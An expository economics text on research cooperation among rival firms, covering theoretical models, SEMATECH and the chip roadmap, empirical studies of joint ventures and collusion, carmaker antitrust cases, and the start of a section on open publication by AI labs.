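In Katz's model, industry-wide agreements were most beneficial when members competed only mildly for customers, when results would have leaked anyway, when partners could share a large part of what they found, and when the work was basic research. Competition matters because it determines who gains. If two firms sell identical goods and compete on price instead of quantity, any cost cut they share lowers the price by the same amount, so buyers get all of the benefit and a venture between the firms would do no research. By contrast, Katz and Ordover point out that firms with complementary products gain from each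 other's progress even if no knowledge leaks, so joint decisions tend to raise their research.

### What exactly leaks?

In 1992 Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang compared the same four cases, and later economists adopted their scheme. They called coordinated spending without sharing an "R&D cartel", sharing without coordination a "research joint venture", and the combination an "RJV cartel" (Hinloopen 1998, *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*). These names can mislead because, in everyday use, "research joint venture" may mean any of the three.

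They also concluded that doing both works best. Kamien and Zang restated this in 1993 in terms of prices, which are lower under the combination than in any of the other three cases. Their model applies the spillover to research spending, whereas d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's applies it to research results. If the firms spend y₁ and y₂, firm 1's cost falls as if it had spent y₁ + βy₂ itself.

The example takes this form if effective spending of Y cuts a firm's unit cost by √Y. A firm working alone then has the same research costs as before.

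| | Fall in unit cost if results leak | Fall in unit cost if spending leaks | Spending by both firms if spending leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 31.6 | 25.0 | $1,042 |
| Coordinate spending only, with equal budgets | 19.0 | 15.4 | $394 |
| Share results only | 28.6 | 12.5 | $156 |
| Do both | 80.0 | 28.6 | $816 |

Doing both still ranks first, but its lead over competition shrinks from 48 to less than 4. Sharing alone falls to last place because little now offsets free riding.

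The gap between the two versions comes from an assumption about duplication. Suppose two partners spend $1,600 each and share everything. If results leak, each laboratory produces 40, for a total of 80, as though the laboratories never found the same thing. If spending leaks, the partners have in effect one laboratory with $3,200, which produces only 56.6. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (Amir, 2000) makes this its main objection to the first model, arguing that the model's validity is doubtful when β is large because research then has increasing returns across firms. In that model, splitting the $3,200 among four laboratories that share everything would raise the total to 113, and adding more laboratories on the same budget would raise it without limit.

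So the figure of 80 is best read as an upper bound, for partners whose work never overlaps. If their laboratories would have done the same research, 28.6 is more realistic. That is slightly better than the 25.0 that competitors achieve in the same version, and it costs 22 percent less. For such firms, pooling mainly saves money and hardly changes the pace of progress.

The broad results hold in other versions of the model. *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers* (Lambertini and Rossini, 2004) uses a model in which research can never reduce costs to zero. In that model, a single laboratory with shared costs was best for both firms and society at every level of leakage, while coordinated spending without sharing helped society only when β was above one half.

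### Partners who cheat or stay out

A venture that does both depends on promises that each partner could profit by breaking. Suppose each firm in the first version of the example has promised a result of 40. If one secretly delivers only 17.5, its profit rises from $2,000 to $2,450, while its partner's falls to $1,156, less than it would have earned by competing. A firm earns even more, $3,394, if it does all its research but shares nothing beyond the usual 20 percent leakage, and its partner then loses $105.

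Splitting costs equally removes the temptation to skimp, for the reason Katz gave, but it does not stop partners from hiding information. A jointly run laboratory helps more because partners can check each other's contributions and see the results, though *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) cites reports of firms that were reluctant to send their best researchers. Partners can also commit money in stages and stop if the others hold back.

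The spillover rate β depends partly on what firms do, although the first models treated it as a fixed feature of an industry. In Atallah's model the partners choose how much to share, and sharing makes results more likely to leak to outsiders. If sharing itself costs nothing, they share either everything or nothing. They withhold results when too much would reach firms outside the venture, and a venture that covers more of the industry is more likely to share. Leahy and Neary add that firms need in-house expertise to use others' results, which lowers the effective spillover and weakens the case for encouraging ventures, even those that share everything.

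The two-firm models also have no outsiders. Atallah cites a study of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which included a whole industry. A firm may prefer to stay out and use the results without contributing. Katz and Ordover add that the same problem arises when partners agree to do less research, since a firm outside the agreement benefits from their restraint without slowing its own work. They infer that partners who wanted to slow technological progress would want as many members as possible. Partners who want an advantage over outsiders have reason to keep the group small. Even a venture meant to speed up research may not work best with every firm in it, since Kamien and Zang found circumstances in which two competing ventures lead to lower prices than a single one.

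Negotiation also takes time and money. According to Atallah, the US Commerce Department estimated that partners need at least a year to agree on a research agenda. When results leak and never overlap, doing both earns each firm $769 more than competing, which would cover a lot of negotiation. When spending leaks, the gain is only $213. Negotiation costs as large as these gains could stop firms from forming ventures that would have benefited society.

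### When nobody knows what will work

In all these models, a firm that spends enough is certain to get its result. Real research is uncertain, and winners may shut others out, but the threshold argument still holds. Katz and Ordover consider a race in which success is worth W to the winner and changes the loser's profit by L. Suppose W is $100 million, L is a loss of $20 million, and extra spending by one firm raises its own chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If leaked intermediate results also raise the rival's chance by 3 points, the rival's expected profit rises by $3 million from its own better chance and falls by $2 million from the first firm's. The partners would want more of this spending than a competing firm would choose. If the leak adds only 1 point, the rival loses $1 million on balance and the partners would want less.

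When partners don't know which approach will work, they also have to choose which ones to try, a choice the early models left out. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2022) examines firms that choose among many projects, only one of which will work. Suppose there are ten equally likely projects and each firm can afford four. If both firms choose the four cheapest, at one unit each, they spend eight units for a 40 percent chance of success. A joint venture could run those four once each and add a fifth. Even if the fifth cost two units, total spending would fall to six units and the chance of success would rise to 50 percent.

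In Brunner and colleagues' model, a research joint venture can raise the chance of success even without spillovers, when competition for customers is mild or borrowing is so expensive that the money saved by avoiding duplicate projects is worth putting into new ones. When competition is strong and borrowing is easy, the partners keep the savings and try fewer approaches than the two firms would have tried between them as rivals.

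### From joint research to joint pricing

The most common objection to research ventures is that partners who meet regularly may start to fix prices. Katz and Ordover describe less overt ways a venture can reduce competition. It can charge its members according to how much they sell, which raises the cost of each extra unit. It can also circulate information about costs and demand, or lead to a joint factory that ends competition in production.

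Such collusion would increase research in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. If the two firms share everything and also set output together, their unit costs fall by 100 instead of 80, because they keep more of the value of their research. But the price rises from $80 to $100. Buyers would be better off if the firms had slightly worse technology but still competed for sales. When little research leaks between firms, even the technological argument for collusion fails. The original article ranked full collusion closest to the ideal amount of research in this case, but the 1990 correction ranked competition closest.

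Later models of research ventures mostly assumed that partners don't collude. The economist Michelle Sovinsky tested this assumption using a change in American policy that made collusion riskier. After the change, the chance that a firm would join a research venture fell by 41 percent among computer and chip makers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among oil refiners. Drops this large suggest that many members had joined partly to collude, although they don't show how many ventures raised prices.

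## SEMATECH, from 1987

In theory, cooperation can either raise or lower what firms spend on research. SEMATECH, the consortium that American chipmakers set up in 1987, gave economists a chance to measure the effect. Its members also helped draw up a timetable for the whole industry's technology, so the case offers evidence about the speed of progress as well as research budgets.

### Fourteen rivals in Austin

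In the mid-1980s, American firms designed good chips but manufactured them less efficiently than their Japanese competitors. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled that Japanese plants got 98 percent of their silicon wafers through the production line, while American plants managed 80 to 90 percent. The Japanese plants also processed two or three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment. Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor urged his competitors to tackle the problem together. A Pentagon advisory board warned in 1987 that the industry's decline might threaten national security, and the Defense Department agreed to pay half of a joint budget of about $200 million a year.

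Fourteen firms, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, paid the other half of SEMATECH's budget. Each owed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). A firm with sales of $50 million would have paid 2 percent, and one with sales of $3 billion only half a percent. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. Members lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months.

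SEMATECH's by-laws barred it from selling chips, and it did not design them. Members could spend as much as they liked on their own research. The consortium accepted only American-owned firms and rejected Japanese companies with operations in the United States.

### From production lines to toolmakers

SEMATECH first planned to run two production lines, using memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T, and to develop better manufacturing methods on them. Some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The staff also found that they could improve little without running a factory at full volume. Moore recalled that SEMATECH spent heavily on the lines and didn't make much progress.

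Manufacturing equipment was a more promising subject. Most American equipment makers were small firms that sold a single kind of machine and were losing customers to Japanese competitors. Every chipmaker needed reliable machines and had to test them before use, so one set of tests in Austin could replace many. SEMATECH increased its spending on projects with equipment makers from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million, more than half its budget, in 1991. It helped them with quality control and told them what chipmakers would need next.

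Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, attribute the change of direction to the difficulty of the original aims. The new work was also practical. About 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money supported projects due to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Firms can share the testing of a machine they will all buy as easily as they can share basic research, where Japanese consortia had seemed to work best.

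*Federal Research* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that two SEMATECH projects with major American suppliers were behind schedule, although members told GAO that the equipment work and the loans of staff had improved their operations. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) concluded that SEMATECH appeared to be on schedule to help the United States regain its lead in chip manufacturing by the end of that year. GAO also advised future consortia to assess their whole industry, including its suppliers, before writing a plan.

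Working through suppliers made it harder to keep the benefits within the group, because toolmakers want to sell to everybody. At first, SEMATECH required suppliers to wait a year before selling nonmembers any equipment developed with its help. Suppliers and nonmembers objected strongly, and the consortium dropped the rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy first, which gave them new machines six to nine months before nonmembers.

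LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that it had stopped developing advanced manufacturing processes and was giving cash to equipment companies. Most of the other members stayed. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production.

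Federal funding ended in 1996 by mutual agreement, after a total of about $850 million. Flamm and Wang (2003) report in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the remaining members then contributed more than before. SEMATECH had begun working with foreign chipmakers in 1995, and in 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH, which soon had eight American and five foreign members. It was still operating after nearly 20 years, when one of its strategists claimed that members earned a 540 percent annual return (Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH’s collaborative model*). The strategist had an obvious interest in that figure, but members had kept paying even though they were free to leave.

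### Did members cut duplicated research?

Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons for rivals to join SEMATECH. If firms joined to commit one another to research whose results leak too easily for any firm to fund it alone, members should spend more on R&D. They should spend less if they joined to share results and avoid duplicating research.

The potential saving from sharing is large. If fourteen equal firms each contribute 1 percent of their sales and the government matches their contributions, the consortium can spend an amount equal to 28 percent of one member's sales. If each dollar of that spending replaces 10 cents of a member's own research, the member can cut its own research by 2.8 percent of sales. Its total research spending, including dues, then falls by 1.8 percent of sales, with no loss of knowledge. If members had instead joined to fund research that nobody would do alone,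 their spending could have risen by at most the 1 percent of sales they paid in dues.

Irwin and Klenow tested these predictions with accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American companies whose main business was officially classified as semiconductors. Only six had belonged to SEMATECH, since members such as IBM and AT&T were mainly in other businesses. After the consortium began, research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales at member firms and from 7.4 to 11.3 percent at the others. New companies that did a lot of research could explain part of the increase among nonmembers. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past and adjusted for its age, its research in the previous year and conditions across the industry.

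| Outcome | Members' change relative to nonmembers, in percentage points | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending as a share of sales | −1.0 to −1.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Profit as a share of sales | +5.4 to +6.7 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Profit as a share of assets | +2.0 to +4.7 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | −0.4 to +5.8 | 3.6 to 5.5 |

The ranges arise because the estimates cover different periods and weight firms either equally or by size. Irwin and Klenow used a fall in research spending equal to 1.4 percent of sales as their typical figure. For the members in their sample, this came to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of all research spending by the sampled firms. The uncertainty was considerable, since one of their main estimates, a fall of 1.3 percentage points, had a standard error of 0.49. That is compatible with a fall of about 0.3 to 2.3 points,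 or $70 million to $470 million a year.

They concluded that sharing fitted the evidence better. Members' profits rose too, as one would expect if research had become cheaper, but profit as a share of sales rose several times more than the saving on research can explain. Something else probably helped members, perhaps growing demand for microprocessors. The consortium had no clear effect on investment in plant and equipment, and the productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether members' technology improved faster or slower. They therefore had evidence that members spent less on research, but could only assume that members learned as much as before.

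Irwin and Klenow also asked all fourteen current and former members directly, but only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

### Problems with the estimate

Flamm and Wang obtained some of Irwin and Klenow's data and could not reproduce many of the results. The published table had swapped the estimates for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. More seriously, one estimate of the change in research as a share of sales was published as −1.04 percentage points but should have been −0.01. Weighting the firms by size still gave −1.53. Applied to members' 1991 sales, the weighted estimate implies a cut in research of about $320 million, while the corrected unweighted estimate implies a cut of only about $2 million.

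The comparison group was also a poor match. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors, and another eleven made only simple parts such as single transistors. All six SEMATECH members were large manufacturers that made many kinds of chips. Flamm and Wang sorted the companies by type, added 46 more and extended the data to 1998.

| Firms compared | Change in members' research, firms counted equally | Change, larger firms counted more |
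|---|---|---|
| Original 71 firms, recalculated | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Original sample, broad chipmakers only | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Original sample, broad and specialised chipmakers | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| Broad and specialised chipmakers, to 1998 | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) |

The changes are in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in brackets. All the estimates are negative, but only some of those that weight larger firms more heavily are clearly different from zero. Research budgets adjust slowly, so the eventual effect could be larger than the first year's. For the original broad and specialised chipmakers, a cut of 1.5 points would grow to about 2.3.

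However, these methods give biased results when a firm's spending depends on its own spending the year before and the data cover few years. Flamm and Wang tried to correct this by studying year-to-year changes and using earlier figures to predict the previous year's spending. This made the estimates too imprecise to establish any effect. At the earlier symposium, Flamm had put the difference between members and nonmembers at about zero. In the later paper, he and Wang concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced members' research somewhat, if such estimates could be believed at all.

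They also disputed what a cut in research spending would mean. When little research leaks between firms, partners who set budgets together may cut research simply to compete less. Sharing can also raise spending when joint work makes further projects worthwhile. Suppose two firms each need the same preliminary research, costing 60, before they can spend 50 on a product that will earn 100. Alone, each would lose 10, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends 80 and earns 100, and their combined research spending rises from nothing to 160.

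SEMATECH did not limit members' own research, so any cut in that research is more naturally explained by members eliminating duplicated work than by an agreement to compete less. The size of the cut remains very uncertain. Flamm and Wang saw members' decision to keep paying after the subsidy ended as the strongest sign that the consortium was useful.

### A timetable for the whole industry

A new generation of chip technology typically shrinks a chip's smallest features by about 30 percent, which halves each transistor's area. Chipmakers need new machines and materials from many suppliers and can't start production until all of them are ready. If nine tools will be ready in two years and the tenth in three, chipmakers must wait three years, and money spent on finishing the other nine sooner is wasted. If the companies all know which tool is late, they can move researchers to it and start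 production earlier without spending more in total.

The industry set out to find these bottlenecks with a "roadmap", a list of the technologies it would need and when it would need them. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, trace the idea to workshops held while SEMATECH was being planned in 1987 and 1988. In 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas to plan the next 15 years. Eleven groups covered subjects such as packaging and lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The planners also divided up the target cost of processing a wafer, allotting 35 percent to lithography. They revised the roadmap in 1994, and it became SEMATECH's strategic plan. The exercise cost about $1 million a year.

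Both roadmaps kept to the industry's usual interval of about three years between generations. The industry then moved faster than planned.

| Smallest feature | Year planned in 1994 | Year it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2001 |

If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same, halving a transistor's area halves its cost. Doing this every three years lowers the cost by 21 percent a year, and doing it every two years lowers it by 29 percent. After six years at the two-year pace, a transistor costs an eighth of what it did originally, instead of a quarter at the three-year pace.

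### Did the roadmap speed up chips?

SEMATECH's plan for 1992 called for much less time between new semiconductor technologies. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, traces the two-year interval between technologies to the roadmap and judges that coordination apparently raised the pace for more than a decade. Flamm had worked with SEMATECH as a consultant in the 2000s. He was more guarded in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004), which called it far from clear that the consortium and the roadmap alone were responsible for the faster pace.

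Competition is an obvious alternative explanation. Korean firms had become major chipmakers and Taiwanese firms were growing quickly, so American companies had good reason to hurry even without SEMATECH. Intel had left the memory business in 1985, and by Flamm's count its manufacturing was three years behind that of the leading memory makers in 1991. It caught up in 1997 by introducing a new generation every two years while the rest of the industry took three, and it then kept to roughly that schedule. Intel's effort to catch up may therefore have set the pace that other companies had to match.

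The dates also leave it unclear whether the plan made in 1992 contributed to the change to two years. Early roadmaps placed the change in 1995, and later editions moved it to 1998. Other economists date it to the mid-1990s. An early date would leave little time for the plan to have had an effect, because lithography machines take years to develop. And since the industry published its roadmaps free worldwide, there is no group of chipmakers without one for comparison.

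The roadmap might have worked partly by changing expectations. Flamm suggested in 2004 that chipmakers had long kept to a three-year schedule because each believed its competitors would. If large customers announced an earlier date, a supplier had more reason to believe other suppliers' tools would be ready too, and to finish its own on time. This could explain how the 1997 roadmap, which planned for another two-year interval, helped sustain the faster pace. It explains less convincingly how the faster pace began, because the planners in 1994 still expected a three-year interval.

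The roadmap's planners continued to expect a slowdown. According to *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000), the 1999 edition had scheduled 130-nanometre chips for 2002, and a year later the planners brought the date forward to 2001. All three scenarios they then considered returned to three-year intervals between chip generations after that. Intel nevertheless kept to intervals of about two years until 2014, after which they grew towards five. Flamm notes that Intel and other firms reportedly withdrew from the roadmap around 2012, but the rising cost and physical difficulty of making smaller transistors can explain the slowdown without their withdrawal.

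Coordination probably did more to sustain the industry's two-year pace than to start it. Quality-adjusted prices for memory and microprocessors fell by more than 60 percent a year in the late 1990s, much faster than two-year generations alone would imply. Flamm attributed much of the difference to temporary causes such as fierce competition.

### Shared tools and rival products

SEMATECH's members probably spent somewhat less on research than they would have without it, but chip technology did not slow down, and by the late 1990s it was advancing faster. Lower research spending is therefore a poor sign of slower progress when firms have been paying separately to test the same machines.

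The members could share this work without giving up much of their rivalry. Their dues were typically a tenth or less of their research spending, and they pooled knowledge about tools they would all buy from other companies. They still designed their own chips and competed for customers, so each could gain by being first to put a new generation into production. In the standard race model, joint owners slow down because they share the prize, whereas SEMATECH's members shared some of the cost of competing but kept separate prizes.

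Companies could also use a common timetable to slow their industry down. Flamm warned that "what the roadmap gives, the roadmap can also take away", and noted that recent editions had proposed longer intervals between generations of memory chips. He thought governments might eventually have to decide where cooperation became collusion. But the roadmap's dates were not binding, and a chipmaker that was ready early had no reason to wait.

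## What studies of many ventures found, 1990s to 2020s

SEMATECH was a single consortium in an unusual industry, but since the 1990s economists have also studied samples of hundreds of ventures. Most of these studies rely on the notices that American firms filed under the 1984 Act to limit the antitrust damages they could face. A large sample reduces the role of luck, but firms choose whether to join. If members do better than other firms, the venture may have helped them, or stronger firms may have been more likely to join.

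### Which firms cooperate?

Firms can be good at both picking up others' knowledge and guarding their own, but the models behind the β = 0.5 threshold usually assume that knowledge leaks equally in both directions. Cassiman and Veugelers (1999), in *R&D Cooperation and Spillovers*, measured these abilities separately, using a 1993 survey of Belgian manufacturers. Their sample was 411 firms that had recently introduced new products or processes. Each firm rated how useful it found patents, trade fairs, and specialist journals and conferences, and how well various methods protected its own inventions.

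Belgian firms that relied more on public information were more likely to cooperate with universities and research laboratories. Those that protected their inventions well were more likely to cooperate with suppliers and customers. A supplier often serves several competitors and may pass on what it learns, so a firm that can't keep secrets has good reason to avoid such partnerships. In the simplest theory, firms gain most from cooperating when their knowledge leaks easily, but these firms seem to have wanted to learn from others while keeping their own knowledge private.

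Cooperation may also change how much of a firm's knowledge leaks. To allow for this, Cassiman and Veugelers calculated average scores for each industry, which reflect conditions that a single firm doesn't control. They found that working with research institutes made public information more useful to a firm, while working with suppliers or customers weakened the firm's protection of its own knowledge. The scores are managers' opinions, so they are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

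### Knowledge gained and business lost

A rival's research can help a firm by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) separated these effects by measuring how much each pair of firms overlapped in the kinds of patents they held and, separately, in the markets where they sold. This was possible because firms with similar technology often sell different things.

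Suppose 60 percent of firm A's patents are in chips and 40 percent are in software, while all of firm B's are in software. On the study's scale of 0 to 1, their overlap is 0.55. If B spends $100 million on research, $55 million of it counts towards the pool of knowledge that A could draw on. A's pool is the sum of these amounts across all other firms. A second pool, weighted by overlap in sales, measures the research of A's competitors.

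Firms in an industry may all spend more on research when its prospects are good, which would make other firms' research look more valuable than it is. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in tax breaks, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects. They concluded that the gains from knowledge were much larger than the losses from rivalry, and that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. This supports the old worry that firms do too little research, but it doesn't show whether joint ventures would help.

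*R&D Spillovers through RJV Cooperation* (Banal-Estañol, Duso and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to research joint ventures. It first repeated the earlier analysis on 9,160 yearly records of American firms from 1985 to 2000. A firm's market value relative to its assets rose by about 3.7 percent when technologically similar firms did 10 percent more research, and fell by 0.7 percent when its competitors did 10 percent more.

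They then added information on ventures. Of the 830 firms in the original data, 185 had joined at least one of 458 ventures. Larger firms, firms with more patents and firms surrounded by more research in their own fields were more likely to join. Banal-Estañol and colleagues used these characteristics, measured in earlier years, to predict membership and correct for firms not joining at random.

| Change in a firm's value when others do 10% more research | Nonmembers | Members |
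|---|---|---|
| Firms with similar technology, main method | +2.5% | +3.1% |
| Firms with similar technology, alternative method | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Competitors for customers, main method | −0.8% | −0.5% |
| Competitors for customers, alternative method | −0.8% | −0.5% |

Members of research joint ventures gained more from other firms' knowledge than non-members did, and lost less to competitors. The main method behind these results assumes that a firm's size, patents and research intensity affect its later value only by making it more likely to join a venture, which is hard to believe. Under an alternative method that drops this assumption, members' estimated protection from competitors barely changes, but most of their advantage in using outside knowledge disappears.

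Partners affected each other differently depending on whether they were competitors or had similar technology. When competitors' total research was held constant and the amount done by a firm's partners was 10 percent larger, the firm spent about 0.4 percent less on research and its value was slightly higher. For partners with similar technology, the same increase was associated with about 0.7 percent more research spending by the firm and a slightly lower value.

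Banal-Estañol and colleagues could not tell whether competitors who became partners had stopped duplicating research or had agreed to compete less, and either could explain a higher market value.

### Did rivals use ventures to restrict output?

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) looked for collusion in firms' market shares. A fall in the partners' combined share is a sign that their venture has hurt buyers. Suppose four identical firms each have a 25 percent share and sell at a price of $36. If two of them form a venture that cuts their unit cost from $20 to $15, their combined share rises from 50 to 58 percent and the price falls to $34. If they instead use the venture to restrict their output, the other two firms expand, the partners' share drops to 33 percent, and the price rises to $40.

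The study used 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999. It compared changes in members' market shares with those of nonmembers in the same industries, and used firms' earlier size and patents to adjust for the fact that firms chose whether to join. It also counted how many direct competitors each firm met across all its ventures. Chevron, for example, met at most 5 of its 31 competitors in any one venture, but 9 in total.

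| Ventures a firm belonged to | Change in its market share over three years, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| With no direct competitors | +3.4 | 2.0 |
| With direct competitors | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| With few competitors (2% of them on average) | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| With more competitors (9% on average) | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| With many competitors (39% on average) | −2.8 | 1.4 |

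Joining a venture made no difference to market share on average, because two opposite effects cancelled out. Firms that cooperated with companies in other markets gained share and spent more on research. Firms linked to many of their direct competitors lost 2.8 percentage points, a substantial loss given their average share of 16 percent. Duso and colleagues estimated that the danger begins when a firm's ventures connect it to more than about 18 percent of its competitors. Of the 678 firms that had joined ventures with competitors, 198 passed that level at some point.

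The estimates are less firm than this threshold suggests, because the gain from working with noncompetitors is only 1.7 times its standard error and official industry categories are often broader than the markets in which firms compete. The theory also has a gap, because a small group of firms would have little reason to collude in a market like the four-firm example. The two partners who restrict output there lose so many customers to outsiders that each one's profit falls from $256 to $200. Collusion could be profitable if the partners' products differed from those of outsiders.

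Partners could also lose market share because they agreed to do less research, since outsiders' costs would then fall faster than theirs and outsiders would take their customers. In that case the test would detect slower innovation, whether or not the partners had also agreed on output. Large ventures might also lose share because they are badly run, but Duso and colleagues found that firms with many partners in other markets gained share, so size alone does not seem to be the problem.

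Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* tests for collusion by studying firms' decisions to join ventures. (An early version is credited to Goeree and Helland; Michelle Goeree now publishes as Michelle Sovinsky.) In 1993 the Justice Department promised automatic immunity to the first company that confessed to a cartel before an investigation began, and it soon offered individuals similar protection. Confessions rose from about one a year to more than one a month. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the policy should not have affected their decisions to join.

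But Sovinsky found that computer and chip makers, telephone companies and oil refiners all became less likely to join. Long-distance telephone companies had been joining about 5.8 percent of the ventures open to them each year, and the policy reduced that rate by a quarter to a third. In several markets, the drop was larger for ventures whose members dominated their industry, as one would expect if those ventures offered the best opportunity to collude. Sovinsky found no significant change in firms' research spending or patents, which suggests that the ventures they avoided had not added much research.

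The main weakness is that the policy changed for every American firm at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The internet boom and the reorganisation of the telephone industry happened in the same years and could also have affected the results. Telephone companies appeared to react in 1993, but the other two industries appeared to react only after the policy was extended to individuals. Sovinsky suggests that telephone companies were more alert because regulators were already watching them, but choosing a different date for each industry makes it easier to find an effect. The results for oil refining were often too imprecise to be statistically significant.

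Prosecutions show that research partners sometimes fix prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing memory chip prices and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron avoided a fine by confessing. These companies had been partners in various research ventures, including SEMATECH, though this doesn't prove that the ventures led to the cartel.

These studies suggest that a venture's effects depend on whether the partners compete for the same customers. Ventures between firms in different markets seem to increase both research and output. Direct competitors tend to reduce their research when they become partners, and those with many such links also seem to restrict output. Branstetter and Sakakibara's results for Japan weakly support this pattern.

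The evidence of harm is mixed. A study of the American chip industry by Klaus Gugler and Ralph Siebert, which Duso and colleagues cite, found that joining a venture raised a firm's market share by about half a percentage point, so ventures between competitors can improve efficiency. The American studies of spillovers and collusion draw on the same government notices, so they are not fully independent.

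### Two groups of carmakers that held technology back

None of these studies measured how quickly products improved. Antitrust investigators have sometimes found more direct evidence, because they can read what partners wrote to each other. In two cases they accused carmakers of using joint research to slow the introduction of cleaner cars.

American carmakers began cooperating on pollution in 1953 through their trade association, after officials in Los Angeles had blamed cars for the city's smog. In 1955 they agreed to license their pollution-control patents to each other without royalties. The Justice Department sued the association and the four largest companies, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, in January 1969. According to its complaint, they had agreed to introduce pollution controls only on a common date, to avoid publicising their own progress, and to limit what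 any of them would pay for an outsider's patent. The complaint alleged that the companies could have fitted a device that returns crankcase fumes to the engine nationwide on 1962 models, but agreed to wait until 1963.

The agreement probably needed little enforcement. Cleaner exhaust benefits everyone in a city, so few buyers would have paid much extra for it. California law also made exhaust controls compulsory only after the state had approved at least two devices, so the companies did not have to install them as long as none of them offered one.

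Outside suppliers upset this arrangement. In 1964 the carmakers told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from other manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers met that date with their own systems. Also in 1964, the head of Los Angeles County's pollution agency publicly accused them of delay, and the county asked the Justice Department to investigate. The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to agree on delays and to license the patents free to anyone. Because there was no trial, no court decided how much sooner cleaner cars would have arrived without the arrangement.

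The European Commission reached a firmer conclusion in July 2021, finding that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had avoided competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Their diesel cars injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more fluid can remove more pollution, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they shared estimates of how much fluid cars would use.

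The carmakers kept the agreement going through regular technical meetings, where each company could learn that the others did not plan to do better. Daimler reported the agreement to the Commission and so avoided a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. The case was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on restricting technical development, without any price-fixing or dividing of markets. The Commission treated the agreement as illegal in itself, so it didn't have to estimate how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been.

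It objected to only some of what the engineers had done together. The companies could agree on a standard opening for filling the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose, but each had to decide for itself how clean its cars would be.

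## Open publication among AI labs before 2020

AI companies in the 2010s published much of their research, whereas the European carmakers exchanged their plans in private meetings. The AI companies regularly built on each other's results within months.

### How companies came to publish

Machine learning was mainly a university subject until 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. Technology companies then began hiring professors. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, who had led the Toronto group, joined Google, and Yann LeCun of New York University agreed to set up a laboratory for Facebook. Both kept their university posts, and their new colleagues continued to publish their research, as academics do.

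Researchers posted papers online as soon as they had written them, often months before a conference accepted them. They also competed on shared benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with a common scoring method. Google did best at recognising ImageNet's photographs in 2014 and Microsoft in 2015, and each published its method. Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, in November 2015, and Facebook released a rival package, PyTorch, just over a year later.

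This openness did not always extend to code. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work but only sometimes released the code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Only 13 percent of the experimental papers offered their code in 2014, and the share grew by about 4 percentage points a year, to around 30 percent in 2018.

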